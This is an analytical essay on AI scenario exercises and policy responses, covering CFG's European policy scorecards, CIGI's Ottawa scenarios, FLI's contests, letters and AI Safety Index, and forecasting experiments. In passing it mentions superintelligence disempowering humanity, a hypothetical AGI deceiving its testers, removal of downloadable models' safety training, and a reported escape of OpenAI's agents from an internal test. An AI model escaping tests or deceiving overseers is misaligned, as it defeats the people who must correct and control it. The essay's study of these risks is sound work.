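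Minimising regret requires no probabilities, but whoever chooses the futures can strongly influence the result. Without Takeoff, A's average rises to 9.25 and its largest regret falls to zero, because it is the best plan in all four remaining futures. A then wins on both tests, even though there is no new evidence about AI and the plans are unchanged. The choice of plans to compare also matters. If Takeoff is included but C is removed, the best score in Takeoff is B's 6, and A's largest regret falls from 9 to 6.

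### Twenty options for Europe

CFG assessed its policies qualitatively and did not calculate regret. According to CFG's *AI Preparedness*, the researchers collected more than forty possible policies, and seven staff members assessed each one independently. They scored each policy's urgency, political feasibility and difficulty from 1 to 3, considered how it would perform and whether it could do harm in each future, and said how confident they were in recommending it. They also voted for their ten favourites. CFG flagged a policy as potentially controversial if three or more staff members saw serious drawbacks in particular futures, but did not automatically rule it out.

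The twenty that remained are meant to build Europe's economic capacity, defend its digital independence, or give it more influence over global rules. They range from a unified capital market to a public research centre for AI modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. Here are CFG's judgements of three of them:

| Future | Special compute zones | Research on safeguards against misuse | Technology for verifying agreements |
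|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable for using AI efficiently | Critical, because downloadable models spread | Less urgent, but a good time to build it |
| Big AI | Essential as an alternative to foreign cloud companies | Less urgent, because few advanced models are downloadable | Moderately valuable for enforcing competition rules |
| Arms Race | Critical, because countries need their own computing power | Essential, because racing developers neglect safety | Essential for making promises credible |
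| Diplomacy | Important as a secure place to check compliance | Helps countries work together on safety | Essential for making promises credible |
| Takeoff | Critical, because countries need their own computing power | Highly valuable for managing very capable systems | Important for keeping records when people can't follow the AI |

Special compute zones are areas where companies could get quick permission to build data centres and their power supplies. Old coal plants would make good sites because they already have strong grid connections. Europe has only about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and permits for a data centre can take more than four years.

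The benefit of research on safeguards is less certain. Once a model is free to download, anyone can remove its safety training cheaply, and CFG acknowledges that it may be impossible to prevent this entirely. In one of the endings to Plateau, a company releases a powerful model with new safeguards meant to resist tampering. A research group breaks them by the end of the year, and criminals use altered versions in a wave of hacking. Yet CFG rates this research as "critical" in Plateau. The rating seems to reflect how badly Europe would need such safeguards more than how likely they are to work. A score like those in the worked example would have to account for both.

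Verification technology would let countries check how others use their AI chips, for instance through logs that nobody can secretly alter and hardware that confirms where a model is being trained. In the Arms Race story, China proposes a pause on military AI and the United States refuses because nobody could check whether China was complying. CFG's writers chose that response, but verification technology would have to exist before negotiators needed it.

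None of CFG's twenty robustness summaries describes a policy as harmful in any future, and the lowest ratings are phrases such as "less urgent" and "less relevant". CFG may have chosen good policies, but the summaries don't include costs, so a reader can't tell how much Europe would lose by backing the wrong one. They also give a single judgement for each future, even though the two endings can differ enormously. For example, CFG calls tax reform critical in Takeoff because automation could wipe out income from work, but tax reform would matter a great deal in the ending where AI makes society rich and hardly at all in the one where humanity loses control.

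CFG warns governments not to pick only the policies they like, because many depend on one another. The AI research centre, for example, would need computing power from the compute zones. But the staff assessed each policy separately, and CFG acknowledges that its method doesn't capture these connections. CFG is also inconsistent about where to start. Its scorecards put hiring AI experts and research on safeguards among the six most urgent policies, but its conclusion replaces them with simpler digital rules and a stronger position in semiconductors.

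A more basic limitation is that CFG looked for policies that would strengthen Europe's position, which isn't the same as making a catastrophe less likely. More data centres would give Europe more bargaining power in an arms race, but they could also make Europe another competitor.

Any action would be hard to trace to CFG's list because several of its proposals already had powerful supporters. Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness had called for a unified capital market, and in January 2026 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised a set of EU-wide company rules.

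Britain's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has an easier route to decision-makers because it works inside the government. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* updates a 2023 set that, according to the office, officials across government have used widely. The new set has five futures built from six uncertainties. GO-Science left policy interventions out of the futures so that officials can add the policy they want to test. CFG's futures already contain laws and treaties, which makes it harder to separate the effect of a new policy from the events in the story. For example, a policy that helps countries keep agreements will look useful in a future where they have already made one.

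### More extreme futures in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise in Ottawa with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They received a background paper in advance and discussed the scenarios partly in small groups.

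*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers combined three uncertainties: how fast AI improves (five possibilities), whether people can control it (two), and whether many developers, two rivals or a single developer lead the field (three). From the 30 possible combinations, they chose five scenarios for 2030. Three of the five involve superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in all or most mental tasks.

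- **AI Stall:** AI is hardly more capable than in 2026 but more reliable, and nearly everyone uses it.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI beats people at many tasks, and one more breakthrough could take it much further.
- **Hypercompetition:** Two or more companies or governments control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower:** One company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- **Rogue ASI:** Nobody controls it, and it destroys or disempowers humanity.

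The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota don't give the five scenarios equal weight. Equal weights would imply a 60 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2030. They argue that governments should have plans even if the chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years were only 5 per cent. They doubt that people could control a superintelligence, but they included two scenarios in which someone does, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

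Their main recommendation is that governments start preparing now for the full range of futures, including the most extreme. They add six more specific ones:

1. Limit AI systems that could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and strengthen defences against such attacks.
2. Encourage people to adopt AI that is reliable and controllable.
3. Decide where to limit the use of AI, for example in launching nuclear missiles.
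4. Negotiate arms control agreements between the leading AI powers.
5. Create checks that stop one person, company or country from using AI to seize power.
6. Prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota also divide measures into "no regrets" policies, which would probably help in most or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which a government would need mainly in one. The first group includes monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping copies of essential knowledge in case the internet has to be shut down. The bets for the Rogue ASI scenario include emergency plans with "kill switches" and the ability to stop anyone in the world from creating a superintelligence. They use "no regrets" more loosely than the worked example does, where a plan has no regret only if it is the best choice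 in every future.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota think governments may have to start both the no-regrets policies and the bets as soon as possible, because AI could advance suddenly and the cost of acting is modest compared with the stakes. The usual advice would be to carry out the no-regrets policies and only prepare the bets. Governments can't pursue every bet at full strength, however. For AI Stall, they suggest removing regulatory obstacles so that people adopt AI rapidly, and for Precarious Precipice, they suggest international limits on how much of society uses AI to make decisions. A government could draft both policies but would eventually have to choose between them.

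The Canadian government helped run the exercise, but that did not commit it to the recommendations, which are the authors' own and may not reflect the views of everyone who attended. Canada could protect whistleblowers and monitor incidents by itself, but a halt to superintelligence would need the United States and China. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to lay the groundwork for agreements that the leading powers could join later.

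Both authors were on the panel that commented on CFG's futures, and they cite CFG's work in their own report, so the two exercises are not independent.

### A proposal for a permanent group

Scenario work often ends with a report, and the report ages quickly. Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed a permanent team that would keep doing the analysis for organisations trying to reduce existential risk from AI. It would look about five years ahead at changes such as these:

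- an AI accident or attack that suddenly makes strict regulation politically possible
- strong evidence that AGI will arrive within a year
- a scandal or hostile administration that stops the American government from regulating advanced AI
- a new competitor, such as Saudi Arabia
- a government takeover of AI development
- a war between the United States and China

For each scenario, the team would work out the best response and then find out what the organisations would do. If the same gap kept appearing, such as a missing research project or a skill that nobody had, the team would recommend filling it early. It might also run simulations to see how leaders worked under pressure. CFG and CIGI mostly recommend what governments should do, so comparing that with what governments would do is a useful addition.

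Buhl thought such analysis was probably scarce because it helps the whole field more than it helps the organisation that pays for it. A trial in which two people studied one scenario for a month would cost only about $16,000 in salaries. But people with the right skills might do more good by working on AI policy directly, busy leaders might not take part, and the team might find little new because so many researchers had already thought about strategy.

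She was only moderately enthusiastic and had spent about 20 hours on the research. Her team had considered launching the project itself, and she published the plan so that others could take it up. She also described ALERT, a related plan for a team of reservists who would help in a major crisis. Its backers looked for a founder in 2022, but the project never started, and its money went to another organisation.

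Some organisations already do parts of this work. RAND repeats its exercises, and CFG says it will keep its policy list up to date, though both work mainly for governments.

### Are robust options strong enough?

A policy that does fairly well everywhere may be too weak for the future that matters most. In the worked example, B scores 6 in Takeoff. But suppose any score below 8 there means humanity permanently loses control of AI. A and B would then both lead to disaster in Takeoff and might score −100. The largest regret becomes 109 for both, while C's is still 8, so C is by far the best choice by this measure.

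CFG's selection method makes this problem worse. CFG favored policies that were politically feasible and useful in several futures, and it acknowledges that important measures may be missing because they suit only one future or face too much opposition. None of its twenty policies would by itself stop anyone from building a dangerous system. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately ignored political feasibility, which is partly why their list includes a halt to superintelligence. They point out that a crisis can quickly make unthinkable policies acceptable, as Covid-19 did.

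One weakness of the objection is that if a single terrible score can decide the result, anyone can control the policy by adding a terrible enough future to the list. Cremer and Kemp made a similar complaint about calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future people. A government still has to judge which futures are plausible enough to include, so it can't avoid thinking about probability altogether.

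A government doesn't have to choose one plan forever. It can start with cheap, reversible steps that keep stronger measures available. Suppose it follows plan A but spends some of the money on keeping plan C ready. Using invented scores again, this might lower its score by one point in each of the first four futures, to 9, 8, 8 and 8. If Takeoff begins and the government switches in time, it scores 7, and its largest regret is 2, which is better than B's 4. If it switches too late, the preparations achieve nothing, it scores 0, and its largest regret is 9.

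Some of CFG's proposals fit this approach. A compute zone requires little public spending, because companies build there only if they see demand. Verification technology takes years to develop, so a government that starts while AI seems manageable could propose an enforceable pause later. Neither is perfectly reversible, since nobody will readily close a data centre that cost billions. Releasing a powerful model for anyone to download can't be reversed at all, so a government that wants to keep its options open should be most careful about such releases.

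A policy's success depends heavily on how much warning officials get. In CFG's Takeoff story, a company releases what it says is the first AGI, and the public doesn't know that the model is already five months out of date. Officials who relied on public releases would react late. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI and superintelligence could be as little as one or two years away. Some European data centres need longer than that to get a permit, which is a good reason to begin the slowest measures first.

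Hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, as CFG proposes, would help governments recognise which future they were in. CFG wants these experts to have real authority, because advisers can spot the start of a takeoff but be unable to act on it. Before a takeoff starts, a government would also have to decide which signs should make it change plans and who may order the change.

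## The Future of Life Institute: imagined futures, open letters and company grades

CFG and CIGI started with several possible futures and looked for policies to suit them. In 2022, FLI instead specified a good outcome and asked people to explain how the world had got there. FLI has also tried to turn warnings into action more directly, by publishing demands for others to sign and by grading AI companies on safety.

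### The worldbuilding contest

Worldbuilding means working out an invented world in enough detail for stories set in it to make sense, as novelists and screenwriters do. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Worldbuilding competition* offered up to $100,000 in prizes for plausible and hopeful worlds set in 2045. FLI thought media portrayals of the future were overwhelmingly dystopian, and hoped that detailed routes to a better future would inspire real projects.

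Entrants had to accept the same ground rules:

- AGI has existed for at least five years, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, and India, Africa and South America are becoming major players.
- The world has avoided major wars and global disasters.
- Life is far from dystopian, and people have good reason to be hopeful.

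Each team submitted four things:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for every year
- two stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about one person's day in 2045
- answers of under 250 words to a set of questions
- an original piece of art, video, music or other media, lasting no more than five minutes

FLI disqualified timelines that covered fewer than ten years and marked down those with smaller gaps. Worlds had to be believable and consistent, but they didn't have to be likely. The entrants were 352 people from 44 countries, in 144 teams. FLI chose 20 finalists and let the public comment on them before announcing the winners.

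The timeline is the most demanding part because a complete one needs 48 events. Contestants have to say what happened in years like 2031, which an essayist claiming that humanity had made AI safe by 2040 could skip. But a team can still write "all major countries sign a treaty" in its timeline without explaining why they signed. Because the rules excluded war and catastrophe, teams also didn't have to show how the world avoided them. ParEvo's writers, by contrast, could take their stories anywhere.

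### Core Central

Lara Mani of CSER brought together seven researchers from her centre and the neighbouring Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Their contest entry, Core Central, shared second prize. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) describes a world in which a supercomputer under Antarctica runs an AGI called Core Central. The AGI delegates work to less powerful "cores" for continents, regions, and services such as health and education. Most people deal only with friendly "avatars", which work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

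Two of the team, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, explained the history behind this world in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, a podcast about the contest. A reader's notes on the site of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, fill in some of the politics. Together they give roughly this sequence:

1. From the late 2020s, funding rises enormously for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend.
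2. A few AI systems run out of control without causing a catastrophe. The scares persuade countries to cooperate. They require AI to be aligned and explainable, and impose sanctions on countries that refuse.
3. Researchers build AGI on a design based on how the human brain is connected. A technique called intent analysis shows them what the system plans to do.
4. The world keeps to a single AGI, because two powerful systems with slightly different aims might come into conflict.
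5. Governments adopt it one after another, since countries that use it do better than neighbours that don't. By 2043 they all have.
6. A United Nations agency with about 10,000 human staff, who work alongside parts of the AI, watches for cores that go wrong.

People could do some of this now. The late 2020s have arrived, so a science ministry could put more money for alignment research into its next budget. CSER's summary calls that funding more important than the United Nations agency. Burden explained in the podcast that the agency can keep an aligned system on course but can't be responsible for aligning it in the first place. Governments could also agree now on what they will do after the first serious scare, including which tests an AI system must pass and what happens to a country that won't apply them.

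The third step is much harder to act on, because nobody knows how to do intent analysis reliably. Burden said that the team wanted an AI that at least tries to do the right thing, and would "just hope that the capabilities take us the rest of the way". He added that a system might deceive its testers, or even itself. A research funder could make intent analysis a goal, but a government can't rely on having it by 2040.

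The fourth step is the most difficult politically. Several companies are trying to build AGI, and in this scenario all but one developer would have to give up. Burden expected technology companies to ask why they couldn't make one too, and said this would need "proper outreach". Outreach seems unlikely to persuade a company to abandon a product worth billions. The story needs a law, a buyout or a treaty here, and someone able to enforce it.

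It is also unclear why every government would join. Burden thought that leaders would struggle to refuse something that visibly improved their people's lives, and that dictators would probably lose power. But a dictator who expected to lose power would have good reason to refuse, and might control the police and the internet well enough to do so. Burden was unsure how he felt about the pressure on countries that stayed out, and acknowledged that a centralised world could become totalitarian.

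### Is it useful to imagine success?

The best argument for the contest is that people who study disasters may never ask what future they are aiming for. Mani said that some of the team had never tried to think optimistically about these futures before. They held back for much of the process, then found that the exercise suggested new ways to talk about risk. She thinks hope can counteract fear and motivate people. Stating a goal also reveals disagreements, which it is better to discover before anyone starts building. For example, some people would welcome a single AGI and a vote on world government, which others would consider the catastrophe to avoid.

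A pleasant ending may make the steps before it look easier than they are. Core Central partly avoids this by including political leaks, dissenters and people who want their own local AI. But the details that make its world feel real are mostly about life after AGI, while the decisions that would determine whether that world survives come earlier. The BlueDot reader gave up trying to understand what a core was and found the exercise less helpful than expected. That is only one reader, but FLI wanted the entries to work as roadmaps, so they need to be clear to people who didn't write them.

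FLI could have kept the hopeful ending and tested how each timeline reached it. A second team could have challenged each timeline, as the red teams did in Arizona, by picking the event least likely to happen and asking who would block it. The timeline's writers would then have had to name someone able to overcome that opposition.

FLI turned eight of the worlds into podcast episodes, though it states on its page for the Core Central episode that it doesn't endorse the ideas in them. Core Central doesn't seem to have led to any law, grant or institution. Mani said on the podcast that organisers of pandemic exercises before Covid-19 often produced long lists of recommendations that never became policy, and that she was working on how to turn such recommendations into policy.

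Two years later FLI held a contest with nearly the opposite theme. *Superintelligence Imagined*, which ran from May to August 2024, offered $70,000 in prizes for creative work explaining the dangers of superintelligence. More than 180 people or teams entered. FLI doesn't appear to have run a tabletop exercise or role-play game of its own in 2025 or 2026. The recent projects on its home page include a declaration, a public campaign and the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting of leaders and advocates in Washington. The nearest thing to a scenario project is its support for meetings that contributed to the Federation of American Scientists' work on converging risks.

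### The Asilomar principles

FLI's home page still describes it as best known for the Asilomar principles. In January 2017 FLI invited AI researchers, company leaders and scholars to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had met in 1975. FLI had gathered proposals from earlier reports on AI, which participants revised in small groups and then voted on. FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

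The principles cover research, ethics and longer-term issues. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Another is that AI systems that improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. A third is that superintelligence should serve all humanity and not one state or organisation. Most don't specify who should do what. For example, the principle on self-improving AI doesn't specify who would set or check the controls.

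Thousands of people signed the principles, including Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, but its resolution placed no duties on companies. Critics considered the principles too vague to enforce. FLI acknowledged from the start that the principles were incomplete and that people could interpret them differently, and saw them as the beginning of a discussion.

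Vagueness probably helped the principles reach 90 per cent support, since rival companies can all oppose corner-cutting as long as no one defines it. It also means no company has had to admit breaking one. In 2026 expert reviewers working for FLI described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement", which is close to what two of the principles were meant to prevent, but both companies could still claim that their controls were strict.

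### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If they couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check that everyone followed them. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

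No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 at the time, but he did not present this as compliance with the letter, which he thought lacked technical detail. In July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

Critics objected from several directions:

- Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other researchers, whose work the letter cited, said that it distracted from harms AI was already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. They wanted rules on transparency and accountability instead. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.
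- The computer scientist Andrew Ng called the moratorium a terrible idea, because only governments could enforce it and he thought it would set a bad precedent for them to halt technologies they didn't understand. FLI wanted governments to step in only if the labs failed to agree, and argued that the pause applied to the largest new models and not to AI research in general.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, refused to sign because six months was far too short. The letter did say "at least" six months, but FLI gave no condition for extending the pause.
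- Some early signatures were fake. FLI stopped displaying new names until it had improved its checks.

FLI also answered the charge of vagueness by publishing policy recommendations that April, including compulsory audits, national AI agencies and legal liability for harm.

In September Tegmark said the letter had had more effect than he expected, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and Britain's plans for an AI safety summit. The letter probably made it easier for officials and scientists to say in public that they were worried. But ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million users within months, was also alarming politicians, so it is difficult to say how much of the political activity the letter caused. Six months after the letter, the labs had adopted neither the pause nor the shared, externally audited safety rules it had asked for.

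### A ban on superintelligence

FLI's one-sentence statement of 22 October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed it. The early signatories included Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump.

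The statement doesn't specify who should impose the ban, which systems would count as superintelligence or how anyone would detect secret work. It also doesn't define "broad" or "strong". Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a statement into policy. Russell, who signed it, replied that it was not a ban in the usual sense, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it could cause extinction. That principle is reasonable, but a regulator would still need to know when to tell a company to stop. Scientists may also find it hard to agree that a kind of system is safe before anyone has built one.

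Improve the News' *Open Letter Calls for Superintelligence Development Ban* summarises a different objection, that AI progress depends on trial and error that computers can't simulate, so no single system could become intelligent enough to dominate the world. If that were true, the ban would be unnecessary but would do little harm, because it would prohibit something nobody could make. It would do more harm if regulators set the threshold too low and stopped useful research as well.

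Opponents of a ban also fear that a country that stopped developing superintelligence would lose to one that didn't. *Control Inversion*, a study by FLI's Anthony Aguirre, argues in response that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of giving it to their makers, so even the winner of the race would lose control. Leaders who accept this argument have a reason to agree to a ban, but they would still want to know whether their rivals accepted it, which is why CFG and others want technology for verifying agreements.

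No country has adopted the ban, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of each other, endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical, verifiable terms, and none promised to go first. The companies didn't say what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, whereas FLI's 2023 letter had answered the first two questions. There is no evidence that the 2025 statement led to these announcements, and the companies' own progress may be a better explanation.

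### How the AI Safety Index works

FLI published its first index in December 2024 and its fourth in July 2026. The latest edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | Example of what reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Whether outside experts test a model before its release |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety test scores, serious incidents, military use |
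| Safety frameworks | 4 | Whether the company has set measurable danger thresholds |
| Existential safety | 4 | Whether it has a credible plan to control very advanced AI |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Protection for employees who report dangers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Whether it publishes the instructions it gives its models |

FLI's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Five of the nine answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

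Seven reviewers from universities and non-profit organisations assessed the evidence. Each graded only the domains in which they had expertise, judging companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. They could give some indicators more weight than others. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The scale runs from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. In the published results, a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches, so Anthropic's 2.66 earns a C+ (2.3), just short of a B− (2.7).

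Meta's results show what the reviewers rewarded and penalised:

| Domain | Meta's grade | Reviewers' main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | More testing than before, but none for manipulation |
| Current harms | D− | Failures to protect children, including a $375 million jury finding |
| Safety frameworks | C− | Strong analysis of threats, but weak on chemical and biological risks, and no power for the board to block a release |
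| Existential safety | F | Has begun to engage with extreme risks, but has no credible plan |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | A reasonable whistleblowing policy, undermined by suppressing dissent |
| Information sharing | D+ | A weak record of disclosure and hostility to safety regulation, though its attitude has begun to change |

FLI gave Meta an overall score of 1.32, just enough for a D+. Meta's six domain grades average only 1.05, probably because converting each domain's score to a letter rounds it down. FLI advised Meta to strengthen protection for whistleblowers, make its danger thresholds measurable and set up audits of its safety framework. Meta could act on the first recommendation within weeks by ceasing to enforce an agreement that forbids someone to criticise it.

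### The grades, and what they leave out

| Company | Summer 2026 | Score | Winter 2025 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
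| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

OpenAI's score was 0.02 short of another C+, so its lower grade doesn't necessarily mean its safety work got much worse. The low marks for existential safety are more striking. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

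The overall grade can be high despite this weakness, because existential safety counts for only a sixth of it. A company with an A (4.0) in the other five domains and zero in existential safety would average 20 ÷ 6 = 3.33, which is a B+. For someone who cares mainly about extinction, the existential safety grade is therefore more useful than the overall one.

FLI acknowledges that its grades depend mostly on what companies publish and that it has to assume their official reports are true. A secretive company with good practices can therefore score worse than it deserves, and a company can raise its grade by publishing a document without becoming safer. In China, binding rules cover some of what companies in the United States commit to voluntarily, so FLI gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer.

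FLI also has a stake in two of the indicators. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed FLI's statement on superintelligence. Answering a survey makes a company more transparent, but a company could have good safety practices and still think a ban is unwise. Russell, one of the seven reviewers, signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and Russell is clearly qualified, but reviewers sceptical of existential risk might have weighed the evidence differently.

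OpenAI ranked first in risk assessment for its broad testing and its use of outside testers. A month after FLI stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test. The reviewers had already noticed a related gap. OpenAI had told FLI that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company, and FLI advised it to assess the risks of internal use before such use began.

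### Has the index changed companies' behaviour?

Tegmark said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post. In its two-page summary of the 2026 edition, FLI is more open about relying on reputational pressure. Competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety, so FLI makes their practices easy to compare and hopes that companies that do badly will suffer damage to their reputations.

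The survey answers are the only change that certainly comes from the index, because the survey would not exist without it. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, presented five leading companies' participation as a win for transparency. But companies can stop answering, as xAI did in 2026.

Whistleblowing policies may be another case. In the summer of 2025, FLI pointed out that OpenAI was the only company to have published its full policy, and Anthropic has since published its own. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that helped FLI with this part of the index, was also campaigning for companies to publish their policies, so FLI deserves at most part of the credit.

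Law probably influences safety frameworks more than FLI's grades do. FLI notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Meta has climbed from an F in 2024 to a D+, but FLI's reviewers linked its change of attitude to new leadership. The selection of companies and the indicators have also changed between editions, which makes the grades harder to compare.

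The companies have moved away from the pause commitments FLI wants. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. A company can argue that pausing alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. The reviewers answered that if every company reasons this way, none will pause, and they wanted the promises to hold regardless of competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative. Three earlier rounds of grades had not prevented this. A company that falls behind could lose customers and investors, which may matter more to it than the embarrassment of a poor grade.

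### Actors, actions and tests

FLI's projects differ greatly in how clearly they say who should act and how anyone could tell whether it worked.

| | Who should act | What they should do | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Central | Mostly unnamed governments and researchers | Fund alignment, regulate AI, keep to one AGI | None |
| Asilomar principles | AI developers in a few cases, otherwise unnamed | Follow 23 broad principles | None |
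| 2023 letter | All AI labs, then governments | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | A public pause that others can verify |
| 2025 statement | Unnamed | Prohibit superintelligence | Two conditions for lifting the ban, neither of them measurable |
| AI Safety Index | Nine named companies | Follow recommendations written for each | The next edition's grades |

The 2023 letter did well on all three counts but still failed, because FLI had no power over the labs and the governments that did weren't ready to use it. By 2026 the US government was ready. According to FLI, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release that June, citing national security. The order restricted access to a finished model and did not stop anyone from training the next one, but it took effect much faster than any public appeal.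 A ban on superintelligence would need an authority of this kind in every country able to build it.

FLI makes smaller demands in the index, and some are easy to check. For example, it told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, and anyone can read the next version of OpenAI's safety framework to see whether that power is still there. The recommendations have no deadlines. FLI could give each one a date and open the next edition with a list of which companies had done what it asked.

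## Whether scenario exercises foresee events

Scenario exercises are harder to check than FLI's advice to companies, because most organisers deny predicting anything and few write down what would prove them wrong. The cleanest evidence comes from experiments on past disputes, where the researchers knew the outcomes but the forecasters did not.

### Acting out real conflicts

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, gave people disguised descriptions of real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a takeover bid for a telephone company. Each description came with a short list of possible decisions. Some participants read the description and picked the decision they thought most likely. Others first worked through how each party would see the situation, which Green and Armstrong call role thinking. A third set played the people involved and negotiated with one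 another. The researchers treated each group's decision as its forecast, though they hadn't asked these participants to forecast anything.

The figures for eight conflicts come from Green (2017), and those for nine from Green and Armstrong's *Role thinking*.

| Method | Forecasters | Conflicts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 9 | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Students | 8 | 32% |
| Judgement of game theorists | 23 specialists | 8 | 31% |
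| Role thinking | 103 students | 9 | 33% |
| Role thinking | 27 naval postgraduates, chosen as experts | 9 | 31% |
| Acting the roles out | Groups of students | 8 | 62% |
| Acting the roles out | Groups of participants | 9 | 60% |

Thinking hard about the other side's position was barely more accurate than guessing, while acting it out roughly doubled the accuracy. A person working alone has to imagine every reply and presumably imagines ones that suit the plan, whereas another person playing the opponent may refuse or take offence.

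Expertise didn't help much either. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices. The experts did little better, and those with more experience were no more accurate than those with less. This is a reason to doubt that senior participants make a tabletop exercise more accurate. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the players only discuss what China might do, which is closer to role thinking than to role play. In Intelligence Rising, other people play the Chinese teams, so the higher accuracy figure is more likely to apply.

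Even that claim is weak. Green and Armstrong reused a small set of conflicts, so a hundred forecasts are far fewer than a hundred independent tests, and both men had long argued for role play. There are also several reasons why the result may not carry over to a technology that has no precedent:

- The participants chose from a list that included the right answer. Nobody has such a list for the arrival of AGI.
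- Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises that players should be somewhat similar to the people they represent. A student can pass for a nurse in a pay dispute. Some AI games also need a player to act as a superhuman AI, and no one is similar to that.
- Each experiment ended with one decision, whereas an AI game covers years of them. If every decision has a 60 per cent chance of matching reality, and the chances are independent, a chain of five has a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent.

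Green also asked experts to list similar past conflicts and rate how closely each one matched, which raised accuracy to 45 per cent. But this method depends on comparable past cases, and there are few good ones for a race to build AGI.

### AI 2027

The most closely watched attempt to forecast that race is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which the project, an American non-profit, published in April 2025. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. These are its main dated claims:

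- **Mid-2025:** Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants, but the agents are unreliable and few people use them.
- **Early 2026:** AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms by 50 per cent.
- **Mid-2026:** China's leadership starts to nationalise the country's AI research.
- **February 2027:** Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model.
- **March 2027:** OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it.
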